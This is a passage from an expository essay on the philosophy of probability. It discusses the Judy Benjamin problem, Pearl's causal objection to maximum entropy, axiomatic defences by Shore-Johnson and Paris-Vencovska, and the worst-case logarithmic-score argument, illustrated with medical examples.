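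**Against the shift.** Van Fraassen found that audiences overwhelmingly left Blue at 1/2. In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (1997) add an argument close to Friedman and Shimony's. Under maximum entropy, any odds other than 1 to 1 raise the probability of Blue, so if Judy knows that she will hear some such odds, it seems she should raise it before the message arrives. On the counting account she needn't, because with many patrols she is nearly certain that the odds will be close to 1 to 1. But then a message of 3 to 1 ought to astonish her, and nothing in the story suggests that it does.

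Grove and Halpern treat the message as a report of what headquarters believes, which turns it into an event that Judy can condition on. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Headquarters has some distribution over the four quadrants. Judy doesn't know which, and starts with equal weight on all of them.
2. Headquarters always reports the odds within Red territory, correctly, and never sends any other kind of message.
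3. Under Judy's starting weights, the probability that headquarters gives to Blue is independent of those odds, so hearing them tells her nothing about it.
4. Judy trusts headquarters and adopts the average of the probabilities it might hold, which for Blue is still 1/2.

They concede that these assumptions are only one plausible way to complete the story, and that a continuous space has no unique uniform distribution. They give equal starting weight to distributions, as the centre-of-mass rule does, whereas maximum entropy gives equal weight to worlds. So the dispute over 0.5 and 0.533 is partly the earlier dispute about equal weights.

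Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, also keep Blue at 1/2. They use Jeffrey's rule, by which a person whose experience changes the probabilities of some alternatives leaves everything conditional on those alternatives as it was, and they support it with a different measure of distance between distributions. As McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, describes it, this amounts to reversing the two distributions in the relative entropy. If $b$ is the new probability of Blue, Judy then maximizes

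$$\tfrac12 \ln b + \tfrac12 \ln(1 - b)$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on $b$, so $b$ stays at 1/2 whatever the odds.

The main argument for the shift comes from Peter Williams, whom van Fraassen thanks in a footnote. If the officer had given a conditional probability of 1 for the Headquarters area, he would in effect have told Judy that she was not in Red Second Company territory. Ordinary conditioning then removes one of four equal quadrants and raises Blue to 2/3. A rule that always leaves Blue at 1/2 contradicts this, and a rule that jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 only at certainty would be strange. Grove and Halpern answer that a report of headquarters' conditional belief, even one arbitrarily close to 1, is different evidence from the fact that Judy isn't in Second Company territory.

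Several later papers defend the shift or try to make sense of it. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach supports maximum entropy and that opponents of maximum entropy misapply assumptions of independence. McCutcheon summarizes the analysis in Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) as a kind of charity, in which Judy assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. In *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon judges the maximum-entropy answer better than leaving the probability of Blue unchanged, but agrees that it violates the principle that beliefs should not change in a direction one can foresee.

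I think the right answer depends on how the officer arrived at 3 to 1, which the story leaves out. If he was counting patrols scattered independently over the map, Judy should raise her probability of being in Blue territory. If he knows that the terrain in Red territory funnels people towards the headquarters, his odds have no bearing on which half she is in.

The same uncertainty affects if-then statements in general. In a handout, McNamara (2024) quotes Eva and colleagues' view that learning "if A, then B" makes A less probable, and contrasts it with Douven and Romeijn's ski-trip example. Harry sees Sue buying ski clothes and then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. He should now think it more likely that she passed. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, argue that Eva and colleagues' strategy for such cases is neither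 very general nor always rational.

### Causes and effects

Judea Pearl objected in the 1980s that maximum entropy mishandles causal information. Suppose we don't know how many people in a drug trial took the drug, so the probability that a given person did is 1/2. Then we learn that 90% of those who take it develop a rash a week later, but nothing about rashes in other people. Under maximum entropy, people who took the drug now count as 1.38 kinds and the rest as two, so the probability that a person took the drug falls to $1.38/3.38 \approx 0.41$, even though a fact about the drug's later effects should not change our estimate of how many people took it.

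According to Bacchus and colleagues, Hunter showed in 1989 that maximum entropy can handle causal information if the information is represented suitably. They report finding a related representation for random worlds that also deals with the Yale shooting problem. In the drug example, we can give each person the property "would develop a rash if given the drug", whether or not they take it. We then require that 90% of the whole population has this property. No constraint connects the property with taking the drug, so the probability that a person took the drug stays at 1/2.

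The repair works because the new property expresses what we meant, that the drug acts the same way on everyone who takes it. It also shows that a percentage leaves out some of what we know. "90% of those who take the drug get a rash" and "80% of those with jaundice have hepatitis" have the same form, and we need causal knowledge to tell which of them should not change our estimate of the group's size.

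### Axioms for a method of inference

Some defences of maximum entropy never mention worlds. In 1980 Shore and Johnson asked what any consistent method of updating on expected values must look like, and laid down four requirements:

- The method gives a single answer.
- The answer doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.
- If we have separate information about two independent systems, it makes no difference whether we treat them separately or together.
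- If we have information about the proportions within a subset, it makes no difference whether we work inside the subset or in the whole system.

They concluded that the method must minimize relative entropy from the starting distribution, which is the same as maximizing entropy when that distribution is uniform. Paris and Vencovská gave a related argument in 1990 for linear constraints like the doctor's. They required, among other things, that renaming the kinds change nothing, that information about unconnected properties be irrelevant, and that small changes in the constraints not cause jumps in the answer.

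Such requirements do exclude rival rules. Suppose 25% of people have blue eyes, 20% have asthma, and nothing connects the two. Maximum entropy gives 5% for people with both. The constraints allow anything from 0 to 20%, so the centre-of-mass rule gives the midpoint, 10%, which treats two unconnected properties as if they were related.

The axioms don't require a large population or a typical individual, but they rely on versions of the other premises. Paris and Vencovská's renaming requirement corresponds to equal weights, since it gives all kinds the same probability when the information doesn't distinguish between them. Shore and Johnson allow any starting distribution. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha 2021) does too, and it derives relative entropy from criteria that include a special role for independence, with Bayes' rule as a special case. In both,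 the difficulty is then how to choose the starting distribution. All three approaches take the list of kinds as given and the constraints at face value, so the Judy Benjamin and overheard election examples apply to them unchanged.

The requirements are also open to dispute. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, examined the claim that consistency singles out maximum entropy. Grove and Halpern cite him for the view that the criteria are plausible but "certainly not compelling", and also on a family of rules that differ in one adjustable number. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* raises the more basic objection, about similar axioms by Csiszár, that none of the theorems shows that a method obeying them will be accurate.

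### Guarding against the worst case

The last defence treats belief as a bet. The doctor announces a distribution $p$ over the kinds, then learns the kind of a randomly chosen person and receives a penalty of $-\ln p_i$ if it is kind $i$. This *logarithmic score* is small when the doctor gave the true kind a high probability. The true proportions could be any distribution $q$ in the solution set, and the doctor minimises the largest possible expected penalty by announcing $\mu^*$.

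The proof takes two steps when the constraints are equations:

1. As we saw from the product form, $\ln \mu^*_i$ has the same average under every solution. So announcing $\mu^*$ costs exactly $H(\mu^*)$ on average, whichever solution is true.
2. If the doctor announces some other $p$ and the truth happens to be $\mu^*$, the expected penalty is $H(\mu^*) + D(\mu^* \,\|\, p)$, which is larger.

For jaundice the guaranteed penalty is 0.974. A doctor who announces that 10% of people have jaundice has an average penalty of only 0.38 if that is true, but 2.80 if everybody has it. Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, gives a short proof of this kind and asks which sets of distributions the result holds for. The result depends on the set being convex, as uniqueness did.

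This argument doesn't use equal weights or need a large population. It still relies on the fourth premise, since it protects only against distributions that satisfy the constraints. It also depends on the list of kinds, because the doctor has to predict every distinction in the list. With white, red and blue objects, the safest announcement gives each colour 1/3.

Instead of equal weights, it assumes a logarithmic score and extreme caution. With a squared-error penalty, the safest distribution has 59.5% of people jaundiced instead of 62.3%. A doctor's real losses are not logarithmic either. Suppose that giving needless antibiotics is a loss of 1 unit and leaving a case of hepatitis untreated is a loss of 1.2. The chance that an unexamined Eric has hepatitis could be anything up to 0.8, so the expected loss could be almost 1 if the doctor treats him, but at most 0.96 if she doesn't. A doctor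 who guards against the worst case and must choose one or the other therefore withholds the drug. A doctor who adopts the maximum-entropy belief of 0.498 prescribes it, because her expected loss is 0.50 from treating and 0.60 from not treating.
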